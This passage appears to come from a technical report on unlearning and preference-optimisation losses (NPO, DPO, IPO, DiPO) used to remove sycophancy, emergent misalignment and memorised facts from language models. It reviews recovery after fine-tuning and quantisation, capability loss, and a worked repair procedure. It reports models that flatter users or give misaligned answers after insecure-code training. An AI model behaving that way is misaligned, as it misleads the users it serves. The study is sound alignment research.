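| Gradient ascent on the model's own responses | 32.11% | 12.66% | 23.12% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| GRPO after supervised fine-tuning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
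| PEARL after supervised fine-tuning | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The first row is a useful control because the original model, which had no hidden habit of misalignment, reached 26.5% misalignment on the insecure code data. The rise from 4% to 14% after gradient ascent on the same data may therefore not be the return of a hidden habit. A behaviour that reappears under direct retraining may have been learned again, so a durability test needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour.

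Penalising the model's own misaligned responses did not reduce the problem. The judge model had no separate category for broken text, so the 32% may include some. Training on insecure code then lowered the rate, which fits that explanation. Penalising bad responses collected from the model itself therefore does not guarantee a good result, at least with gradient ascent, where the push away from those responses never weakens.

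Ordinary maths and coding data did not bring this misalignment back. Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and PEARL all ended below 1%.

### Facts that return after fine-tuning

Most research on whether NPO's effects last has tested forgotten facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama-2-7B chat model forget ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and checked whether it could again give those authors' full names.

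One harmless dataset contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, phrased the same way as the forgotten questions. With all three methods, training on the second dataset brought back more of the forgotten names, even though it never mentioned those authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first dataset recovered nothing, while training on the second recovered names within a few updates.

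Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the stock phrases around the names. Many answers begin with words like "The full name of the author is", so unlearning lowers the probability of those words far more often than that of any one name. Fine-tuning on the same phrasing restores the stock words, and the names return with them. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget questions in many ways before gradient ascent, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps. A behavioural forget set could have the same weakness. If every flattering response begins with "You're absolutely right", NPO may suppress that opening more than the flattery.

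In the same study, recovery rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a single test at the end can miss its peak. Safety training with refusals, including DPO, was far more vulnerable to similarly phrased data than the unlearning methods. Training the model to refuse instead of stating the fact therefore did not make the suppression last longer.

Other results depend on the later training. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model answered 26% of questions about hazardous biology correctly after NPO and 51% after three passes of further training on samples from the forget set. This is a severe test because the further training included the removed material.

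*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found that almost none of the target information suppressed by NPO returned in GPT-2 Medium. After a weaker NPO run, 71.0% of the information was still recoverable, and after a stronger run, 32.0% was. Further training with the paper's recovery method changed these figures to 71.3% and 32.0%. The same method had recovered much more when ordinary continued training, rather than NPO, had hidden the information. The paper warns that results from one model and one unlearning method do not establish general robustness.

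*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason why harmless data can restore a fact. NPO may lower the total probability of all answers that contain the fact while leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. Training on related text can then raise that total again through shared weights. This explanation covers facts learned in fine-tuning, but not those learned in pretraining.

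The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another possible cause. Standard NPO tends to end at a sharp minimum, where the forgetting depends on very precise weights and small changes to them can undo it. If so, changes that don't come from training could also undo the forgetting.

### Facts that return at lower precision

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs to run by storing its weights in fewer bits. It rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. In a common version, the spacing is the largest weight in a block divided by 7 at 4 bits and by 127 at 8 bits. If the largest weight is 0.7, the spacing is 0.1 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits.

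*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the failure of unlearning at 4 bits to rounding, since NPO with a retain loss typically changes weights by less than one 4-bit step. If NPO moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24, for example, both values round to 0.2 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.232 and 0.243, so the change survives.

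*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the effect on MUSE, a benchmark that tests how well a model has forgotten Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. The scores below measure how much the model still knows about the texts it should have forgotten. The NPO runs included a retain loss.

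| Model | Books, full precision | Books, 4 bits | News, full precision | News, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 59.4 | 36.8 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| After NPO | 13.7 | 34.2 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| Retrained without the texts | 28.9 | 24.1 | 33.1 | 36.0 |

When their weights are rounded to 4 bits, the NPO models retain almost as much knowledge of the forgotten texts as the models that never went through unlearning. Word-for-word recall of the books also rises, from 12.4 to 70.9. The retrained models show no comparable jump, so rounding does not raise these scores in general. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that 8-bit results stay close to full-precision results.

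*DurableUn* (2026) likewise found that facts returned after quantisation to 4 bits but not to 8. NPO had failed to remove the facts in that set-up even before quantisation, so the result is not a test of NPO.

Rounding the weights could also undo a small repair made with IPO or DPO, because it affects them regardless of which loss changed them. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model should run the behavioural tests on the 4-bit version.

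### From facts to behaviours

These results on facts only partly apply to behaviours. A model can't produce an invented author's name unless it retains some trace of it, so a name that returns after unrelated training must have survived the unlearning. Flattery can return even if the unlearning removed what the model was trained to do, because most models flatter to some degree before anyone trains them to, and new data can teach them to do it more.

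NPO can weaken a learned writing style without restoring the model's earlier one. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) applied NPO to English and Dutch models that had learned to imitate a set of texts. After NPO, and before any further training, the models' output was less similar to those texts but still closer to them than the original models' output.

Harmful behaviour may return when an unlearned model is fine-tuned further. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses a different unlearning method, which trains a model to forget everything outside a chosen domain, including how to answer harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on only 400 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, attacks on the model succeeded about 40% of the time.

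In He and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on 6,000 maths and coding examples did not bring back the misalignment caused by insecure code. The experiments differ in their methods and behaviours, but also in their later training data. Alpaca trains a model to do what users ask, which is close in form to complying with a harmful request, while maths problems have little in common with bad advice. Yoon and colleagues found that form had a similar effect with facts. A demanding test of a sycophancy repair would therefore train the model afterwards on harmless conversations in which the assistant agrees with users who are right.

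## Measuring and limiting the cost to general capability

Training that removes a learned behaviour can also make a model worse at arithmetic, factual recall and following instructions, because these abilities depend on the same weights. Most measurements of this decline under NPO come from unlearning research, and many use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark about invented authors.

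### TOFU and its two scores

TOFU has 200 profiles of fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Because the authors are fictional, a second model trained only on the others has no information about the ones to be forgotten. This retrained model is the standard of comparison.

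Both scores use a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same sentence pattern. With $|a|$ as the number of tokens in an answer,

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents turn each probability into a typical probability per token. A ratio of 0.2 means that, by this measure, the wrong answers are on average a fifth as probable as the correct one.

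**Forget quality** is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. A high value means that the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Forget quality isn't comparable between the 1% and 10% forget sets, because a high value is easier to get with fewer questions. With 40 questions about two authors, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions can reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues sampled, the limit is about 0.11.

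**Model utility** is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which come from applying three measures (the per-token probability of the correct answer, the word overlap with it, and the truth ratio) to three sets of questions (about the retained authors, real authors and general facts). One very small number can pull a harmonic mean close to zero. If eight of the nine are 0.7 and the last is 0.01, the mean is 0.08, so a utility near zero doesn't show that all nine have collapsed. None of the nine measures mathematical ability or how well the model follows formatting instructions.

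### NPO at 5%, 10% and 50% forgetting

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the forget set, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32. They tested NPO alone and NPO with a retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. When the forget set was 5% of the data, only the NPO methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

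Most of these results appeared as graphs. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran the methods and reported the numbers, averaged over five seeds, in *Distribution Preference Optimization*.

| Method | 5%: forget quality | 5%: utility | 10%: forget quality | 10%: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.000001 | 0.62 | below 0.000001 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0 |
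| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.000003 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

With NPO alone, the model lost three quarters of its utility at 5% and almost nine tenths at 10%. NPO's shrinking weight slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes, but it did not prevent a collapse in these runs. Adding the retain loss restored most of the utility.

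The retain loss also improved the forgetting, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that it preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. The model then answers questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong details, much as the retrained model does.

A retain-loss weight that suits one forget set can be wrong for another. When the forget set was 50% of the data, NPO with a retain loss of ordinary weight reached a forget quality of only about 0.001, though this was still better than the other methods. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the retain loss by 5, forget quality rose above 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55. They used a weight of 12 for the 90% forget set. For the 10% set, however, raising the weight from 2 to 5 made forget quality worse, although utility kept improving.

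Part of the difference between forget-set sizes may come from training length. Ten passes take about 63 updates at 5%, 125 at 10% and 625 at 50%, so the model has more time to drift when the forget set is larger.

The numbers in the table are also best cases, because Qin and colleagues report results from the epoch with the highest forget quality. Finding that epoch requires a retrained model, which a developer correcting a learned behaviour normally doesn't have.

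### Larger losses on general tests

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models after hazardous biology knowledge had been removed. It measured general knowledge with MMLU and checked whether the models still followed instructions on a set of common-sense questions. The table includes RMU, which scrambles a model's internal state on the forget texts instead of lowering the probability of a response.

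| Method | Zephyr-7B: MMLU | Zephyr-7B: follows instructions | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 99.0% | 63.8 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 42.6 | 0% | 46.2 | 89.8% |
| NPO | 43.7 | 0% | 50.6 | 76.4% |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 95.4% | 55.8 | 0.8% |
| RMU | 57.5 | 98.4% | not given | not given |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. NPO removed 44% of Zephyr's score above that level, and SimNPO removed 27%. RMU removed 3%, so a model can forget this material without losing much general knowledge.

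The instruction-following results do not support a ranking of NPO and SimNPO, because the order reverses between the two models. The second model's identity is slightly uncertain, since it is given as Llama-3-8B in the table's caption but Qwen3-8B in the text.

A developer who measured only MMLU would have missed most of the damage NPO did to Zephyr. After NPO, the model scored 43.7 on MMLU but had an instruction-following rate of 0%. The likely reason for the gap is that MMLU software usually compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model does not have to write anything. Gu and colleagues show an NPO model answering a question about a withdrawn painkiller with repeated, meaningless tokens. On their open-ended questions about world knowledge, the original Zephyr answered 1,591 correctly and the NPO model answered 53. Three other damaged models also scored exactly 53,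 which looks more like a floor in the scoring than a measure of the knowledge each model retained.

A test that offers "I don't know" as an option can mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem to admit ignorance. When that option was always last, the NPO version of the second model chose it 71.0% of the time. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with an irrelevant sentence, the model chose the sentence 71.1% of the time. It had learned to avoid the first four options. Shuffling the options exposes this, and on Zephyr it brought both rates down to about the 20% expected from guessing.

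### What could explain the gap

The training settings would be the natural place to look, but Gu and colleagues downloaded the NPO and SimNPO models from Hugging Face and do not give their $\beta$, learning rate or retain weight. Several differences could contribute:

- A weak retain loss, or none, would make the Zephyr result similar to NPO alone on TOFU, where utility also collapsed.
- A very small $\beta$ would keep NPO close to gradient ascent for longer.
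- The TOFU facts come from a short fine-tuning run, while a model learns biology throughout pretraining, alongside much that it should keep.
- TOFU's utility score contains no test of following instructions, so similar damage could have gone unnoticed there.

One proposed explanation is wrong. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues argue that NPO's loss grows without bound once the bad response has become much less probable than under the reference model, as it does with gradient ascent. With $r$ as the response's current probability divided by its reference probability, the formula gives

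$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\, r^\beta \to 0 \quad \text{as } r \to 0$$

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss starts at 13.9. It falls to 0.13 after the log-probability has dropped by 50, and to below 0.001 after a drop of 100.

Another part of their argument is better supported. A model can make a response less probable by raising the logits of unrelated tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the NPO models put nearly all their probability on a few choices of first token, which is the kind of concentration the squeezing effect predicts.

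### IPO and the problem of matched settings

In the two comparisons described earlier, IPO did slightly (not significantly) better than DPO on school mathematics but lost more accuracy in the Qwen3-8B sycophancy study. The second result is weak evidence about the squared loss itself, because IPO probably widened the margin much further than DPO did at the same $\beta$.

Zhang and colleagues tuned each loss separately in their artificial classification problem. The best $\beta$ was 1 for NPO and 0.1 for DPO when the forget and retain inputs came from different regions, and 10 for NPO and 5 for DPO when they came from the same region. NPO's best learning rate was also 10 times higher when they came from the same region. The best rate for gradient ascent was 10 times lower than NPO's in one case and 500 times lower in the other. These values come from a classifier with 128 trainable weights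 and won't transfer to a language model, but they show that comparing losses at one shared setting can easily favour the wrong one.

A fairer comparison is to train with each loss at several settings and plot general accuracy against the rate of the habit. If accuracy is 60% with IPO and 57% with DPO when each has reduced false agreement to 10%, IPO is better for that repair. Comparing only the final checkpoints would confuse this difference between the losses with a difference in how much each run changed the model.

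### Retain losses and KL terms

A retain loss makes chosen good answers more probable while the main loss lowers the probability of bad ones. A KL term keeps the model's whole distribution on retain prompts close to the reference model's. It needs no written answers, but it also preserves the reference model's faults. If the retain prompts include ones where a sycophantic reference model flatters the user, the KL term would preserve the flattery that the developer wants to remove.

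In Qin and colleagues' TOFU runs, adding a KL term to gradient ascent at 10% gave a utility of 0.33, while adding a retain loss gave 0.48. They don't report corresponding numbers for NPO.

Retain losses help less reliably on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) measured the model's knowledge of the texts it should forget and the texts it should keep.

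| Method | News: forget | News: keep | Books: forget | Books: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 53.0 | 45.8 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| Retrained model | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |

On the news articles, the retain loss preserved most of the useful knowledge, but much of the unwanted knowledge also remained. On the books, it preserved very little under NPO. Other groups that ran NPO with a retain loss on the news articles reported forget scores of 54.6 (Qin and colleagues) and 36.6 (the quantisation study described earlier). Results for the same method can therefore range from fair success to near failure depending on who runs it.

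A retain loss may also protect only what its data covers, as the cheating experiment with gradient ascent suggested.

### A positive target for the same prompt

Unlike retain examples, which cover other prompts, a positive target gives the model a response to learn for the prompt where the bad response occurs. Training can then move probability from the bad response to the target.

The simplest target response is "I don't know", but models trained to give it can also start refusing questions they should still answer. In Qin and colleagues' TOFU runs, DPO with refusals as the preferred responses and a retain loss ended with a utility of 0.02 on the 5% forget set and 0.05 on the 10% set. Zhang and colleagues saw similar models claim ignorance on common-sense questions. In the second model Gu and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on refusals left general ability nearly intact but barely reduced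 hazardous knowledge, with accuracy falling from 71.1% to 70.7%.

AltPO (Alternate Preference Optimization), from 2024, uses constructed alternative answers as the preferred responses. In Qin and colleagues' runs at 10%, its best seed had a forget quality of 0.58 and a utility of 0.56. NPO with a retain loss had 0.45 and 0.55, but those are averages, so AltPO's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

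When a model gives a plausible alternative to a fact it learned about an invented author, the alternative is also false. Such answers can still score well on TOFU, because the benchmark compares the model with a retrained one that also makes things up. Gu and colleagues regard a fabricated substitute as dishonest and worse for users than an admission of ignorance. Repairing sycophancy doesn't require choosing between the two, because a model that stops agreeing that Sydney is Australia's capital can give the correct answer, Canberra.

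Distribution Preference Optimization (DiPO), Qin and colleagues' own method, builds its target from the model's logits and needs no written answer. At each position it takes the most probable tokens, for example the top 5%, and copies their logits into a vector $m$, with zeros for all other tokens. If $z$ holds the original logits, then

$$\pi_f = \text{softmax}(z - \alpha m), \qquad \pi_m = \text{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$$

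where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On the forget set, a DPO-style loss pulls the model towards $\pi_f$ and away from $\pi_m$. On the retain set, the two swap places. DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86 and a utility of 0.57 at 10%. Both halves seem to matter, since combining the forget half with an ordinary retain loss raised utility to 0.65 but cut forget quality to 0.00003.

DiPO looks less suitable for inverting a habit. Subtracting $\alpha m$ multiplies every top token's logit by $1 - \alpha$, so their order does not change when $\alpha$ is below 1. If "Yes" has a logit of 10 and "No" has 8, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 turns them into 5 and 4. "Yes" is then 2.7 times as probable as "No" instead of 7.4 times, so agreement is less dominant in the target but still more probable.

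### Penalising only some of the tokens

Most words in a bad response are harmless, and penalising all of them damages the model's ordinary use of language. Zhou and colleagues divide each response into unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace, and general words, such as "was born in". They separate the two using either GPT-4 or DistilBERT, a small model that predicts each word from the rest of the text. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general.

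In Zhou and colleagues' tests on TOFU at 5%, NPO reduced the utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%, to about 0.20. The general words became less probable even though the loss didn't penalise them, because the model uses the same weights to predict both kinds of word. When Zhou and colleagues added a preservation loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the general words, utility fell much more slowly.

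Their full method also replaces NPO with a penalty on the unwanted tokens' logits:

$$L_{\text{LPL}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar z_{\text{ref}} - \bar z_\theta)\big)\right]$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average logit of the unwanted tokens. Unlike NPO, a penalty on the logit does not directly raise other tokens' logits, so the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they already had. In the earlier example of a rare agreement, gradient ascent cut the agreement's probability from 1% to 0.2% and the correction's from 30% to 22.7%. Lowering only the agreement's logit to reach the same 0.2% would instead raise the correction's probability slightly, to 30.2%.

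However, subtracting the same amount from every logit at a position lowers this loss without changing any probability, so the loss can fall even if the model has forgotten nothing. The preservation loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method keeps more than 85% of utility at 5% and 70% at 10%. On MUSE, the method kept less knowledge than SimNPO with a retain loss, scoring 43.7 against 45.8 on news and 40.2 against 52.7 on books.

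Marking the words that express a habit is the hard part. A birthplace is one or two tokens, but flattery can run through a whole paragraph, and answering "Yes" is wrong only when the user is wrong.

### Penalties inside DPO and weights that change

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* adds a punitive loss to a paired loss. It compares three forms of this penalty on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers and the score is corrected for their length.

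| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 41.8% |
| DPO with unlikelihood penalty | 41.4% |
| DPO with NPO penalty | 43.9% |
| DPO with SimNPO penalty | 46.4% |

The best NPO penalty had a weight of 0.01, and the best SimNPO penalty had a weight of 1. For each penalty, the table gives the best result from a search over settings ranked on the same benchmark, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. The gains are in the quality of chat answers. The paper leaves tests of reasoning, factual accuracy and safety to future work, so it's unclear whether the penalty protects general capability or reduces it.

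The strength of a penalty can also change during a training run. This makes sense if the penalty's effect changes too, as Wang and colleagues found for DPO. In PPO and GRPO, where the model learns from its own samples, the negative updates never settled into a steady direction and seemed to keep the model from committing too early to one kind of answer.

Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the balance between positive and negative updates during training. They report that this outperforms the unmodified methods in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use. These results are promising for paired losses, but they don't establish that a schedule would work for NPO without a retain loss, which has no positive update to balance.

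### A procedure for the agreeable model

Suppose a developer wants to repair the agreeable model from the first section, which endorses 90% of false claims, corrects 5% and evades 5%. The model's results and the limits below are invented.

1. **Set limits before training.** The developer wants the model to correct at least 80% of false claims and contradict at most 6% of true ones. Accuracy on neutral prompts, now 61%, may fall to 59%, and the rate of following format instructions, now 98%, may fall to 96%. Detecting a two-point drop in accuracy takes a large test. With 5,000 questions for each model, the standard error of the difference is about one point, and using the same questions for both usually reduces it.

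2. **Choose the loss.** After setting aside the flattering answers, half of what remains is evasion. If NPO cut agreement to 10% and the other answers shared the rest in proportion, corrections would reach only 45%. The developer can write good corrections, so a paired loss makes more sense, and IPO allows control over the margin. NPO with a retain loss would be reasonable if nearly all the remaining answers were already corrections.

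3. **Choose the target or $\beta$.** The developer measures the bias $b$ towards agreement on every pair and finds that it is below 6 for 90% of them. A target of 8 requires a $\tau$ of 0.0625. A pair with a bias of 6 would invert once its margin had covered three quarters of that distance. The developer shortens or removes the few pairs with much larger biases instead of raising the target for all. If the software averages over tokens and the responses have 100 tokens, the equivalent $\tau$ is 6.25. For NPO, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would halve the weight when a response had fallen to a ninth of its reference probability, the same proportion as a fall from 90% to 10%.

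4. **Collect the retain data.** One part consists of users who are right, with answers that agree. Another has neutral questions, and a third has ordinary instructions, mathematics and formatting tasks. Someone checks the answers, because copying them from the agreeable model could preserve its habit.

5. **Set the retain weight.** IPO's gradient coefficient starts at 16 with a target of 8. If both losses sum log-probabilities over tokens, a retain weight of 4 gives the retain examples a quarter of that coefficient at first. Beyond a margin of 6, the retain coefficient is the larger one, so the average margin may settle below 8. The developer also tries weights of 1 and 16, each with two or three learning rates.

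6. **Save checkpoints and test each one.** The tests let the model write full answers and use prompts outside the training data. One run might look like this:

| Step | Average margin | Corrects false claims | Contradicts true claims | Neutral accuracy | Follows format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1% | 61% | 98% |
| 50 | 3.1 | 38% | 2% | 61% | 98% |
| 100 | 5.9 | 74% | 4% | 60% | 97% |
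| 150 | 7.0 | 84% | 5% | 60% | 97% |
| 200 | 7.6 | 86% | 11% | 58% | 93% |

7. **Stop at the first checkpoint that meets every limit.** Here that is step 150. Step 200 is closer to the IPO target and corrects slightly more false claims, but it breaks the other three limits. An NPO run needs the same rule even more, since its loss has no target at all. The developer then tests the chosen checkpoint once on prompts that played no part in the choice, at the numerical precision planned for release.

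If no checkpoint passes, the order in which checkpoints break the limits suggests what to change. If neutral accuracy falls before corrections become common, the developer lowers the learning rate or adds more general retain data. If the model starts contradicting users who are right, the developer adds more examples of justified agreement. If corrections stop increasing while the other measures stay within their limits, the developer compares the margin on new prompts with the bias on those prompts, and raises the target margin only if the training pairs have already reached it.
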